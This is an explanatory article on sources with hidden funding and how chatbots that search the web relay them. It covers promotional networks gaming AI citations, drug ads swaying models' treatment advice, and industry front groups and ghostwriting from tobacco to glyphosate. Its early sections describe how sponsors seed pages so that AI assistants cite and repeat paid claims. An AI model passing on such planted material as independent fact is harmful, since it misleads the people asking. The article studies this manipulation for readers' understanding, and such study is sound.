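# Sources with Hidden Funding and How Language Models Should Weigh Them

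## What hidden funding is and how a language model uses sources

Hidden funding is financial support for a source that an ordinary reader would not learn about. The source may be a scientific paper, a think tank's report, a charity's advice page or a product ranking on a website, and the sponsor may be a company, a trade association or a government. Chatbots that search the web now read these sources and pass their contents on to people who never open them.

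Suppose someone with a fatty liver asks a chatbot which brand of liver tablets is best and safest. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put buyers' questions to nine AI assistants. One page that the assistants cited was titled "Liver pills for fatty liver? Eight rankings to help choose liver-support products". It ended by advising readers to choose a brand with clear clinical data, gave one brand as the example, and urged patients to keep taking it. That brand is a client of a network of accounts that publish paid promotional articles on Chinese content platforms. This does not prove that anyone paid for that page. The researchers attribute 466,357 promotional articles to the network, including 448 under variants of the question of which liver-support tablets to buy. Of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, between 4.5% and 20% traced back to the network. The lower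 figure counts only pages by the network's own accounts, while the higher one counts every page that names the client in question, including genuine press coverage.

### Terms, and three questions to keep apart

Astroturfing means presenting a paid campaign as the spontaneous view of citizens or independent experts. In one such network, an account on the video and article platform Bilibili has a name like a news outlet's and has published 915 promotional articles for 44 clients, but has only three followers. A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while serving a sponsor whose role is hidden or played down, such as a patients' alliance that campaigns for a drug's approval with undeclared money from its maker. Ghostwriting means writing a paper that other people publish under their own names without disclosing who wrote it. For example, staff of the chemical company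 Monsanto contributed to a review of the weedkiller glyphosate that outside scientists signed.

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, usually financial, that creates a risk of biased judgement whether or not bias occurs. A product review website that earns a commission on each sale it refers has one even if every review is honest. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet* relays the complaint that many publishers, short of advertising revenue, recommend products for such commissions without testing them. Disclosure means telling the reader about the interest. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) discloses after its conclusion that one author has a Whitehead Scholar award and another a Stanford fellowship and a US Air Force research grant. A disclosable tie is funding, employment or collaboration within the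 period an author must report, which each journal sets for itself.

People arguing about sponsored sources often conflate three questions: who paid for a source, whether its reader could know that, and whether its claims are false. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

A stem-cell clinic's website doesn't hide the clinic's interest in selling treatments, but its claims can still be doubtful. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Businesses selling treatments made up 23.4% of the sources in the answers, ranging from 0.8% for Grok to 53% for Meta's Llama. Many of these businesses made unsupported claims about what their treatments could do.

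A hidden advertisement can also be accurate, for example when the tablets it promotes work exactly as described. Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable as advertising, and Tang and colleagues point out that by this standard an unlabelled article promoting a client is covert advertising "even if accurate".

A page can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Do alcohol industry-funded organisations act to correct misinformation?* examined the websites of seven charities and nonprofit companies that the alcohol industry funds, including Drinkaware in the United Kingdom and DrinkWise in Australia. On pregnancy and infant health, the most common problems were missing information, pages that worked badly, and information ordered in a way that framed or obscured its meaning. Checking such a page sentence by sentence might reveal no errors, but knowing who funds the site would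 give a reader reason to look for what is missing. The reader would still need medical evidence to know what alcohol does to a pregnancy.

### From a question to a cited answer

Most chatbots that search the web use some version of retrieval-augmented generation. The system fetches documents, and a language model writes an answer from them. Advertisers pay the chatbot's operator, but a sponsor can try to influence the documents without paying the operator. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed operators' documentation and found that most ads were clearly labelled and set apart from the answer. It found no publicly documented system that auctions places inside the generated text. A sponsored article that the system retrieves as a source enters that text by a different route, in six steps.

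**Query.** The system turns the user's question into one or more searches, and their wording affects which sources it finds. Wong and colleagues asked Google's AI Overviews and the search engine Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. They compared the two sets of cited pages by Jaccard similarity, the number of pages in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. Identical sets would score 1. A sponsor who knows how buyers phrase their questions can therefore write pages to match a particular phrasing.

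**Search.** The system looks up the query in an index of pages collected by a crawler and receives addresses, titles and short extracts. It cannot retrieve pages outside the index. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that websites blocking Google's AI crawler were significantly less likely to be cited in its generative search than to appear in its ordinary results. A newspaper may block the crawler to protect its articles, while a company promoting a product has an incentive to allow it. Blocking may therefore increase the share of promotional pages among those available to cite, though the study did not test this.

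The same study found that generative and ordinary search retrieve substantially different pages, which gives sellers who rank poorly in ordinary results a second chance. A trade called generative engine optimisation has grown up to use this chance by writing and formatting web pages so that chatbots will cite them. In March 2026 a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed organisations mass-publishing sponsored articles, made-up product reviews and invented expert credentials for this purpose (World Internet Conference, 2026).

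**Ranking.** The system scores the candidates and keeps a few. The score depends largely on how well a page's text matches the query, often together with the date and the host site's standing, and none of these measures who paid. Tang and colleagues show that promotional titles fit these criteria closely. Of 28,317 recommendation titles that the network's core Bilibili accounts posted in 2026, 63% advertised a "top 10"-style list, 51% included the year and 50% repeated the query's keyword. The accounts hardly needed readers, and the median one on Bilibili had nine followers, but they benefited from the host site's standing. Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, drew 27% of its citations in the researchers' pilot test, and 41% in a second set of questions, from Baidu's own self-publishing platform. Articles there benefit from the platform's reputation even though no editor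 has reviewed them.

Most of the information about a source's origin can disappear when a web page is prepared for a language model to read. Extraction software commonly tries to keep only the article and discard the menus, banners and footer. This removes any line in the footer naming the site's owner, and may also remove a "sponsored" badge if the page's designer made it an image or a separate box. Many systems then cut long documents into passages and give the model only those most similar to the query.

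The software might cut a 6,000-word journal article into twenty passages of 300 words each. If the user asks whether a pesticide is safe and the software keeps the three passages closest to the question, it will probably keep parts of the abstract, results and discussion. It leaves out the competing-interest statement, which is in the last passage and consists of company names and grant numbers that do not resemble a question about safety. It also leaves out acknowledgements and the funding line in a press release, which often comes under the notes for editors.

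After a search, a language model usually has only the passage, a title and a web address. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) reproduced these conditions to test models' media literacy, labelling each document with its address and including irrelevant documents like those a search also returns. An address is a provenance signal, an observable fact about where a document came from, like an author, a date or a stated sponsor. It identifies the publisher but not who paid. Some assistants open the whole document and may well receive the funding disclosure too. But extracting more of the text only helps if the document names its sponsors, and documents with hidden funding often don't.

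**Writing.** The model now composes an answer from the passages. Each source has some source weight, which is how much it affects the answer. The answer can leave out context that the passages contained. Wong and colleagues searched Google and Perplexity for 13 disputed diagnoses, such as adrenal fatigue. When they entered only the name, both search engines always mentioned the dispute. When they asked for the symptoms, Google's answers mentioned it for 56% of queries and Perplexity's for 69%, although the sources discussed the controversy. Some answers also left out the sources' motives. One answer on whether a medication was effective drew on funded advertisements without identifying them as such. Another cited the American College of Pediatricians, whose name suggests a professional body, without explaining that it is a socially conservative advocacy group.

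Those systems date from 2025, and later ones may handle the same queries better. But even when a model receives a label, it may not discount the labelled content. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a controlled test of 12 models on 33 physician-written clinical cases. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Similarly, in Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, every model could identify the more reliable sources, but none consistently acted on that judgement.

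Finally, the system cites its sources by attaching links to its sentences. *Advertising in AI Models* contrasts conventional search, which shows a ranked list with paid entries labeled, with a chatbot, which gives a single distilled answer. Jeremy Snyder, who led the stem-cell study, described the result as "a sort of ground truth with a little link". The link looks much the same whether it leads to a health ministry or a clinic.

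A citation lets a reader check whether the page supports the sentence. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) did this on a large scale by comparing the answers' claims with the text of the cited pages. Such a check can catch a claim that the model invented or distorted, but not one that a sponsor planted in the page. Tang and colleagues followed a bicycle brand whose promoters call it the "king" in a hierarchy of one king and four queens. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and in one of them it cited two pages that both supported the claim. The two pages shared a passage of 2,630 characters, so they were not independent sources.

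### How sources reach a model through training

Sources also shape a model during training, before anyone asks it a question. Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. A sponsored article contributes to these adjustments in the same way as an independent one. After training, the model can answer from its parameters without searching, but they include no catalogue of the documents it was trained on.

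Funding is much harder to trace when a model answers from memory than when it retrieves pages. A retrieved page has an address, so an investigator can open it, look up its owner and search for payments. An answer from memory comes with no address, and if the model supplies a reference when asked, the claim may have come from somewhere else. A claim may also have reached the model through a ghostwritten paper, a press release about the paper, news stories based on the release and forum posts based on the news, none of which included the sponsor's name. Even if the training text included a disclosure, the model may not connect it with the claim when it answers.

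Outsiders rarely know what a developer's collection contains. According to researchers cited in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026), the data that chatbots draw on includes question-and-answer forums and social media, and its scientific content is typically limited to freely available articles, which make up 30–50% of published studies. That figure does not show whether sponsored research is more or less common in these articles than in the rest of the literature.

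Researchers have to design their tests to show which route a claim took. Ahdritz and Kleiman invented the government agencies, crimes and disasters in their synthetic test documents, so a model that repeated a "fact" about them could only have got it from the document it was given. How quickly a claim appears in answers can also indicate its route. The March 2026 broadcast featured a service that had got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. Developers do not normally retrain their models that fast, so the product almost certainly came in through search.

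The routes also differ in how long an influence lasts. If a publisher takes down a sponsored page, the page drops out of retrieval once the search index updates, unless copies survive elsewhere. A claim a model learned in training can persist until the developer changes the model. If a retraction is published after the training data was collected, the model won't have it unless the system happens to search for one.

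## How companies have hidden their part in research and advocacy

Companies that hide their part in a debate usually pay an intermediary, such as a research institute, a coalition or a public relations firm. The intermediary finds an expert whose credentials carry more weight than the company's, and the expert publishes. Journalists and officials then repeat the findings, often without knowing who paid for them. A company may skip one of these steps or carry it out openly. In several of the best-documented cases, anyone could find out who the sponsor was, but the company hid its purpose or its control over the work.

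### Tobacco

In December 1953 American researchers reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice caused tumours. That month the heads of the largest US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 the companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. They promised to fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with advisers who had no interest in the cigarette trade.

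The companies signed the advertisement, and the committee had "tobacco" in its name, so their sponsorship was open. They concealed the committee's purpose and their own knowledge. Hill & Knowlton had advised that the word "research" in the name would lend weight to the committee's statements, and it supplied staff to run the office. Eleven months before the advertisement, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had written in an internal survey that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In a 1969 memo, an executive at Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product". *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), which introduces a tool for searching industry archives, reports that the memo leaked from the Federal Trade Commission in 1981.

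The committee's first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. The committee funded real scientific research, but much of it dealt with other questions about cancer and heart disease, and the companies used it to keep saying that the science was unfinished. *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings et al., 1991) reports a survey of researchers with grants from the committee's successor, the Council for Tobacco Research. More than 90% of those who replied agreed that smoking causes serious and fatal disease. Industry lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects" for use in lawsuits and hearings.

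In 1988, as attention turned to secondhand smoke, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose name didn't mention tobacco. Scientists who took its grants could truthfully acknowledge the center without revealing the tobacco connection to ordinary readers, though specialists knew who the founders were. In *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict of Interest*, Barnes and Bero (1996) compared center projects reviewed by outside scientists with those company executives had approved themselves. The projects approved by executives were more likely to concern secondhand smoke and to support the industry's position.

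Philip Morris hid its role more thoroughly with The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. A month later Ellen Merlo, a Philip Morris vice-president, wrote that the company's "overriding objective is to discredit the EPA report". The public relations firm APCO then set up the coalition for the company, with a former governor of New Mexico as its chairman. The coalition presented itself as a group of scientists, former officials and businesses who wanted better science in policy. *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) reconstructs the plan from internal files. APCO recommended launching in smaller cities, where it expected fewer cynical reporters, and combining secondhand smoke with other disputed regulatory issues so that the coalition would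 not look like a tobacco project.

The industry also trained people to repeat its message. Its lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute, ran sixteen conferences between 1975 and 1988 under the name "College of Tobacco Knowledge". Akselrad and Proctor found that the hundreds who attended included company staff, wholesalers, lawyers and public relations agents. Attendees learned to say that smoking and health was "still a question" and that statistics cannot prove a cause. The "dean", Walker Merryman, told the last class, "when you leave here, let it stay here".

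A smoker's lawsuit made some internal papers public in 1988, 34 years after the Frank Statement. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages from Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In 1998 the companies reached a settlement with 46 US states that required them to put millions of documents online and dissolve the Council and the Center for Indoor Air Research. By then, the Center's files had been closed for ten years and the sound-science coalition's for about five. Ong and Glantz published their account three years later.

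The US government had meanwhile sued the companies under racketeering law. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for half a century and had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" about smoking, partly through the research bodies. The companies appealed, arguing among other things that the US Constitution protected their statements as free speech and that the 1998 settlement had already removed the risk of further fraud. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009. Historians' readings of the tobacco files therefore have unusual support, because a judge heard the companies' answers to the same documents before ruling. No court has tested the evidence in this way in the other cases described here.

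### A review for the sugar industry

The sugar trade had its own research body, the Sugar Research Foundation, whose first scientific director, Robert Hockett, joined the tobacco committee in 1954. In 1965, as newspapers were reporting a possible link between sugar and heart disease, the foundation commissioned a literature review from Harvard nutrition researchers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in two parts in 1967. The reviewers played down the evidence against sugar and concluded that people could prevent heart disease by changing the fats they ate.

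A 1967 review by three Harvard researchers did not disclose that the Sugar Research Foundation had funded it. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) showed that the foundation had paid $6,500 for the review, about $49,000 in 2016 money. The foundation had also set the objective, supplied articles for the reviewers to consider and received drafts. After seeing the last draft, its vice-president, John Hickson, told the reviewers that it was "quite what we had in mind". These letters were in two scientists' papers in university libraries and had not been released by court order. The funding was exposed 49 years after the review was published.

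The Sugar Association, the foundation's successor, conceded that the foundation should have been more transparent, but pointed out that journals did not normally ask for such disclosures then. The *New England Journal* began asking for them only in 1984. In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) disputed the whole interpretation, arguing that the Harvard researchers already held these views, that many respected scientists shared them, and that industry grants were ordinary at the time.

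The letters show that the foundation knew what conclusion it wanted and chose reviewers likely to reach it, but not whether the money changed what they wrote. This selection matters to readers even if every reviewer was sincere, because the foundation had no reason to fund an equally prominent review by scientists who blamed sugar. Monsanto's ghostwriting on glyphosate went further.

### Coca-Cola's network of scientists

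Coca-Cola's case shows how a sponsor can use the reputations of several experts at once. Professors at the universities of Colorado, South Carolina and West Virginia led the Global Energy Balance Network, a non-profit that started in 2014. They argued that the public and the press focused too much on diet as a cause of obesity and too little on lack of exercise. Coca-Cola had given $1.5 million to start the group, and the group's website did not mention the company at first.

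The concealment failed within about a year. Yoni Freedhoff, a Canadian obesity doctor, asked the group who funded it, and the group then listed Coca-Cola as a funder on its site. In August 2015 Anahad O'Connor of the *New York Times* reported the gift in *Coca-Cola Funds Scientists Who Shift Blame for Obesity Away From Bad Diets*. O'Connor also found that the group's web address was registered to Coca-Cola's headquarters. One of the professors said the members had not known how to register a site themselves.

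The professors and the company said at first that Coca-Cola had no control over the group's work. But emails that the Associated Press obtained in November 2015 showed that the company had helped choose the group's leaders, edited its mission statement and suggested material for its website. The University of Colorado returned $1 million, the network closed, and Coca-Cola's chief executive, Muhtar Kent, acknowledged that the company had not been transparent enough about its involvement. In September, the company had already published a list of the health research and partnerships it funded. Unlike the sugar industry, Coca-Cola left traces that outsiders could search for in a domain registry and in the emails of public universities, which are subject to US states' open-records laws.

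### Fossil-fuel coalitions and the Suncor documents

Oil, coal and car companies often worked through associations whose membership was public. The Global Climate Coalition, which opposed limits on emissions from 1989 to 2002, was openly a business group. ClimateFiles' *1997 Newspaper Advertisements by ClimateFacts.org, Global Climate Coalition, trade associations and unions* documents advertisements that the coalition and several trade associations placed in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* during the negotiations for the Kyoto climate treaty. Readers could see who paid for the advertisements, but not that the coalition's own scientific advisers had said in 1995 that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established.

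That advice became public because US car dealers and manufacturers sued Vermont over its vehicle-emission rules. Papers from the coalition's science committee entered the case during discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Andrew Revkin reported on the papers in 2009, fourteen years after the advisers wrote their advice. William O'Keefe, a former leader of the coalition, told Revkin that its leadership had not known of any gap between the advisers' views and the public campaign.

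*Global Climate Science Communications* (1998), a plan drawn up by a team that the American Petroleum Institute convened, proposed a front group. The Global Climate Science Data Center would be a non-profit educational foundation in Washington with respected climate scientists on its advisory board. Companies and associations with "a major interest in the climate issue" would lend it its first staff. "Victory", as the plan defined it, would come when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". An environmental group passed the plan to the *New York Times* within weeks. Industry representatives confirmed that it was authentic but said that nobody had formally approved it, so it is evidence of what the planners wanted, not of what they carried out.

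The latest of these disclosures concerns Suncor, a Canadian oil company. Dembicki (2026), in *Suncor Helped Lead Climate Denial Group Spreading ‘Uncertainties’*, describes papers of the Petroleum Communication Foundation, a Canadian body that presented itself as a balanced educational source and said it did not lobby. In December 1997, days after the Kyoto negotiations ended, the foundation sent out speaking notes describing experts as "divided" on whether people were to blame for warming. In a fact sheet that year, it said the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change "says very little about the timing or magnitude of climate change, if any". This was wrong, as the panel had projected about 2°C of warming by 2100, with a range from 1 to 3.5°C.

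Patricia O'Reilly of Suncor sat on the foundation's board when it issued the fact sheet. The papers took almost 29 years to become public, and they appeared in DeSmog, an outlet that campaigns against climate denial. DeSmog's headline claims more than the papers show. O'Reilly's seat on the board does not show who wrote the fact sheet or whether she approved it, and Dembicki acknowledges that Suncor may not have denied climate change directly. Suncor said in a 2020 court filing that it "has never denied climate change, and never funded any research in that regard". The claim about research could be true even if Suncor helped to pay for the foundation, because a fact sheet is not research. Suncor also did not hide all its memberships. When the Canadian Petroleum Products Institute gave evidence on climate policy to the House of Commons of Canada, its vice-president named Suncor as a member.

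On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard arguments on whether the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, may sue Suncor and Exxon over climate damage, as CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026) reports. The court is not deciding whether anyone was deceived. More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the ruling, according to Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, as may the chance of further discovery. The court had not ruled by early December.

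### Bayer's bees and the work of public relations firms

Hill & Knowlton and APCO worked for the tobacco companies in the background. Bayer's campaign on bee health shows more of what public relations firms do, because the firms that worked on it described their work when they entered it for industry prizes.

Bayer makes neonicotinoids, insecticides that scientists have linked to the decline of bees. Between 2012 and 2019 it ran a bee-care programme under its own name, with a $2.4 million research centre in North Carolina, a travelling exhibition and, from 2015, "Feed a Bee", which gave away seeds and asked people to plant flowers. According to PR Daily's *Video drives awareness of successful social media campaign*, the stated aim was to teach the public why bees matter and how to help them.

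The consultants had other aims as well. Boren (2026), in *Bayer's 'Feed a Bee' campaign was used to fight bee protections*, quotes prize submissions from 2016 and 2018 by the firm Porter Novelli. The firm's first goal was to protect Bayer's "license to operate", meaning enough public acceptance to carry on as before. It also wanted to "court and neutralize" critics and to "own the conversation online" with a steady supply of good news. The programme's 2017 public relations budget was $1.6 million, while grants for planting flowers came to less than $400,000. Porter Novelli listed among its results that it had worked with Bayer's lobbyists against "anti-Ag laws in six states", twice its target.

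Bayer spent little on much of the repetition. Feed a Bee produced 28 articles and news segments and 117 local partnerships, according to PR Daily's *Bayer's #FeedABee campaign delivers 200,000 seed packets while raising awareness*. On its first anniversary, the research centre announced that North Carolina's governor had proclaimed a Honey Bee Day. U.S. Right to Know's *Is it science, or crisis PR?* quotes Robin Cohn, a crisis communications specialist, who was surprised that reporters covering the centre had not asked about Bayer's products. Bayer also convened a panel of well-known bee scientists. According to documents that U.S. Right to Know obtained, the panel avoided the subject of neonicotinoids' effects. A text about bees that leaves out insecticides can still be accurate in every sentence, as can the alcohol charities' pages on pregnancy.

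By 2015 the trade press had reported that the bee programme was nominated for crisis-management awards. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against the pesticide industry, later used Florida's open-records law to obtain a newsletter in which a Bayer executive celebrated one of those nominations. The lobbying target became public only in December 2026, eight years after the later submission.

Boren's investigation also appeared on DeSmog as *Inside the Bayer ‘Bee Care’ Campaign That Helped Kill U.S. Environmental Laws*, but the submissions do not show that the campaign helped kill any laws. They do not name the six states, and a firm competing for a prize has reason to exaggerate its influence. Public records show that Bayer spent $37,500 on lobbying in Minnesota in 2017, the year legislators there dropped a proposal to regulate treated seeds, but bills fail for many reasons. Boren also dates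 the firms' involvement to 2015, but Porter Novelli worked on the 2014 programme and was already a finalist for that work by spring 2015. The submissions are much better evidence that the campaign about flowers had a political purpose, because the consultants had no motive to invent one.

Bayer did not answer Boren's question about which states it had targeted. A spokesperson said the company "remains committed to keeping pollinator health top of mind" and that working with conservation groups, academics, farmers and government agencies gave its efforts more impact. Mastermind Marketing did not respond, nor did Omnicom, which owns Porter Novelli and a third agency, BBDO.

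### The archives, and a tool for searching them

Most of what outsiders know about these methods comes from a few collections of documents. The largest is UCSF's Industry Documents Library, which grew out of the tobacco files and now holds about 150 million pages from several industries. Columbia University and the City University of New York run ToxicDocs, which covers chemicals and other toxic substances. R.J. Reynolds added 160,993 documents to its court-ordered website in 2000 but none in 2023 or 2024, after the order expired in 2021.

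General-purpose chatbots usually cannot open these archives. Akselrad and Proctor, of Stanford University, built INDRA, which gives a language model restricted access to them. The user searches the combined collections and selects documents. The model, Anthropic's Claude, receives only those, up to 500,000 tokens (fragments of words), or roughly five scholarly books. It must cite a document for each factual claim and mark any statement that comes from its training or its own interpretation. A separate program without a language model then compares every quotation with the scanned text and removes any it cannot find.

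In its developers' tests, INDRA fabricated none of 3,643 quotations. Claude Sonnet 5, given the same documents but without INDRA's safeguards, credited genuine quotations to the wrong document 5.1% of the time, and 9.2% when it had more to read. INDRA's corresponding rates were 0.5% and 0.6%. When Sonnet 5 had no documents, 65% of its responses contained quotations that nobody could verify.

Researchers can also use INDRA to compare published conflict-of-interest statements with internal company documents. Akselrad and Proctor's example is the weedkiller paraquat and its possible link to Parkinson's disease. In a confidential 2009 presentation, Syngenta described a consultation with scientists under the guidance of the pathologist Sir Colin Berry, reported their conclusion that no link existed, and promised a publication in 2010. Berry's paper questioning the link appeared that year and,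 according to Akselrad and Proctor, did not disclose the work for Syngenta. Journalists first reported on the company's internal documents in 2022. Syngenta maintains that the evidence does not show that paraquat causes Parkinson's disease.

Checking that a quotation is accurate does not show whether its writer meant it. After a 1970 change in US court rules widened discovery, cigarette companies told staff to write guardedly, and some memos were written with a future judge in mind. INDRA sometimes takes such text at face value. Given extracts from Exxon's employee magazines, it once concluded that the company had treated climate as a "taken-seriously physical phenomenon", although Exxon had told staff in the same magazines that global warming was unproven. INDRA's developers call this the gullibility problem. The developers disclose their own interests. Proctor testifies for plaintiffs against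 cigarette makers, and the project's funders include the Climate Social Science Network but not Anthropic.

The archives are a biased sample of industries. They hold the most on companies that Americans sued over products whose harm a court could assess, and little on businesses that never faced a large lawsuit. Researchers have only tens of thousands of pages of internal fossil-fuel documents, a tiny fraction of UCSF's holdings, but the difference reflects how far the lawsuits have progressed more than how much each industry concealed. Some collections are deliberately selective. The Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group, chose the 101 documents in *Climate Fraud 101* to show that oil companies lied.

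The delays before these arrangements became public are just as hard to generalise from. They range from a few weeks for the American Petroleum Institute's plan to 49 years for the sugar review, and an average would be too short because it would leave out every arrangement that is still secret.

Other ways of obtaining documents correct some of this bias but introduce biases of their own. Open-records laws cover public universities such as Colorado's, but generally not private ones such as Harvard. Climate Investigations Center's *Overview of Imperial Oil Document Archive Published on ClimateFiles.com* covers more than 300 papers that came from an archive in Canada, without a lawsuit, and were available only because someone had kept them.

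Careless web design can reveal a company's part sooner than any of these. Amr and Stewart (2026), in *Manufacturing Petro-Populism*, a report for Greenpeace Canada, used search-engine results and a website's code to trace a network called Energy in Action. On one of the site's pages they found the logos of 25 organisations, along with agendas for meetings with funders in July 2025 and January 2026. Ronson (2026), in *Fossil fuel advocacy in Canada, behind closed doors*, described documents for one such meeting as "hiding in plain sight". The material became public nine months after the second meeting, while some of the people who attended were presumably still campaigning. Greenpeace opposes the fossil fuel industry and calls the network's members front groups. A shared website and a meeting with funders do not prove that every member is one, since some may be open about whom they represent.

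## The ghostwritten glyphosate review and its later authority

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of research on glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. The authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, Robert Kroes, a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht, and Ian Munro, a toxicologist at Cantox Health Sciences International in Canada. They concluded that under "present and expected conditions of use" Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Scientists and government agencies cited the review for a quarter of a century. For the last eight of those years, anyone could read emails suggesting that Monsanto's staff had written much of it. The journal retracted the review in late November 2025, and 66 researchers have called on it to reverse the decision.

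Who wrote the review and whether glyphosate causes cancer are separate questions.

### The acknowledgements and the emails

The review disclosed some of Monsanto's involvement. Its acknowledgements thanked the company's scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and named "key personnel at Monsanto who provided scientific support". A reader who got that far in the 49-page article could tell that the company had helped, but not that its employees might have drafted the text. Retrieval software would probably drop the acknowledgements, as it does competing-interest statements.

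The evidence that Monsanto drafted the review comes from a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. In 2017 the case made internal Monsanto emails public. In one from 2015, described in KQED's *Emails reveal Monsanto's tactics to defend glyphosate against cancer fears*, the executive William Heydens proposed that the company "ghost-write" a new paper. Monsanto would save money by doing the writing itself, and outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names so to speak". Heydens added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

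Heydens was in a position to know how the 2000 review was written. *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (Undark, 2026) reports that the review names him as someone with whom its authors had discussed the work, and that the email's recipient had also been involved. But the email does not show which sections Monsanto drafted or how much the three authors changed. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's part "did not rise to the level of authorship". Williams' college said in 2017, after a quick review, that it had found "no evidence" that he had broken its rule against ghostwritten papers. Christopher Borgert, the pharmacologist who organised the campaign to reverse the retraction, doubts that Williams would have signed someone else's words. But he told Undark that if events were as the email describes, the Monsanto staff "probably should have been authors".

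The emails had little effect on the review's standing. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that three other glyphosate papers with Williams as an author received long corrections in 2018 because they had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement. The 2000 review stayed unchanged. Martin van den Berg, the editor who eventually retracted it, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him before July 2025 and that two "parallel information streams" had failed to connect.

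### How the review became an authority

The complaint came from Alexander Kaurov, an astrophysicist who now studies science and society at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. Neither is a toxicologist. Their study, *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025), traced the review's influence through scientific articles, government documents and Wikipedia, using AI to process more text than they could read. Kaurov said in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* that they were studying ghostwriting in general and that this was "just a random paper". Few ghostwritten papers, however, have left such a clear trail or attracted so many citations.

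Kaurov and Oreskes report in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* that the review ranks in the top 0.1% of academic literature on glyphosate by citations, and that the vast majority of papers citing it do not mention its origins. That omission would be unsurprising in papers written before 2017, when the emails were still secret.

Published citation totals for the review differ by a factor of two. Retraction Watch took its figure of 614 from Web of Science, which indexes a selected set of journals. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, the toxicologist Ian Shaw gives 1,311, while Borgert's group writes "over 1,200". Neither names a database, but Google Scholar is the most likely source because it also counts theses, reports and preprints. All three totals date from around the time of the review's retraction, so new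 citations cannot explain the gap. The review's citation rank is more informative than any of the totals because it compares the review with other papers on the same subject.

Government bodies cited the review as well. The Canadian Forest Service used it in a 2011 publication to answer whether glyphosate causes cancer, and described reviews by "highly qualified professional toxicologists" as the most credible sources available. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Health New Zealand cited it without caveats even after 2017. Health New Zealand's 2024 guidelines cited it to show that glyphosate has low acute toxicity, meaning that a single exposure is unlikely to poison someone, which is a separate question from whether it causes cancer.

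A citation does not show that a decision depended on the paper. A 2016 report for New Zealand's environmental regulator cites the review, and Shaw infers that the review influenced the report's finding on cancer, but the citation shows only that the report's author knew of it. According to the EPA's *Glyphosate* page, the US agency does not rely directly on review articles but uses them to find individual studies, which it assesses itself. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that the two disputed review papers were among some 700 references on mammalian toxicology in its assessment, and that its experts were "under no illusion" about the authors' links with companies. Kaurov and Oreskes therefore have better evidence that the review shaped what people read about glyphosate than that it changed regulators' decisions.

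Wikipedia is the clearest example of authority passing from one source to another. Kaurov and Oreskes examined the edit histories of its articles on Roundup and glyphosate-based herbicides and found that several editors had tried to note that the review was ghostwritten, but higher-level editors had kept the notes out. Defenders of the citation argued that a peer-reviewed journal had published the review and never retracted it.

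This rule is sensible for volunteers, who would otherwise have to judge toxicology papers themselves. But it treated the journal's silence as approval of the paper, when the journal had never examined the emails. Kaurov suspects that nobody had asked for a retraction because everyone assumed someone else would. One Wikipedia editor pointed out in 2018 that "multiple non-controversial and more authoritative sources" supported the same content, so the editors could have dropped the citation without changing what the article said about safety.

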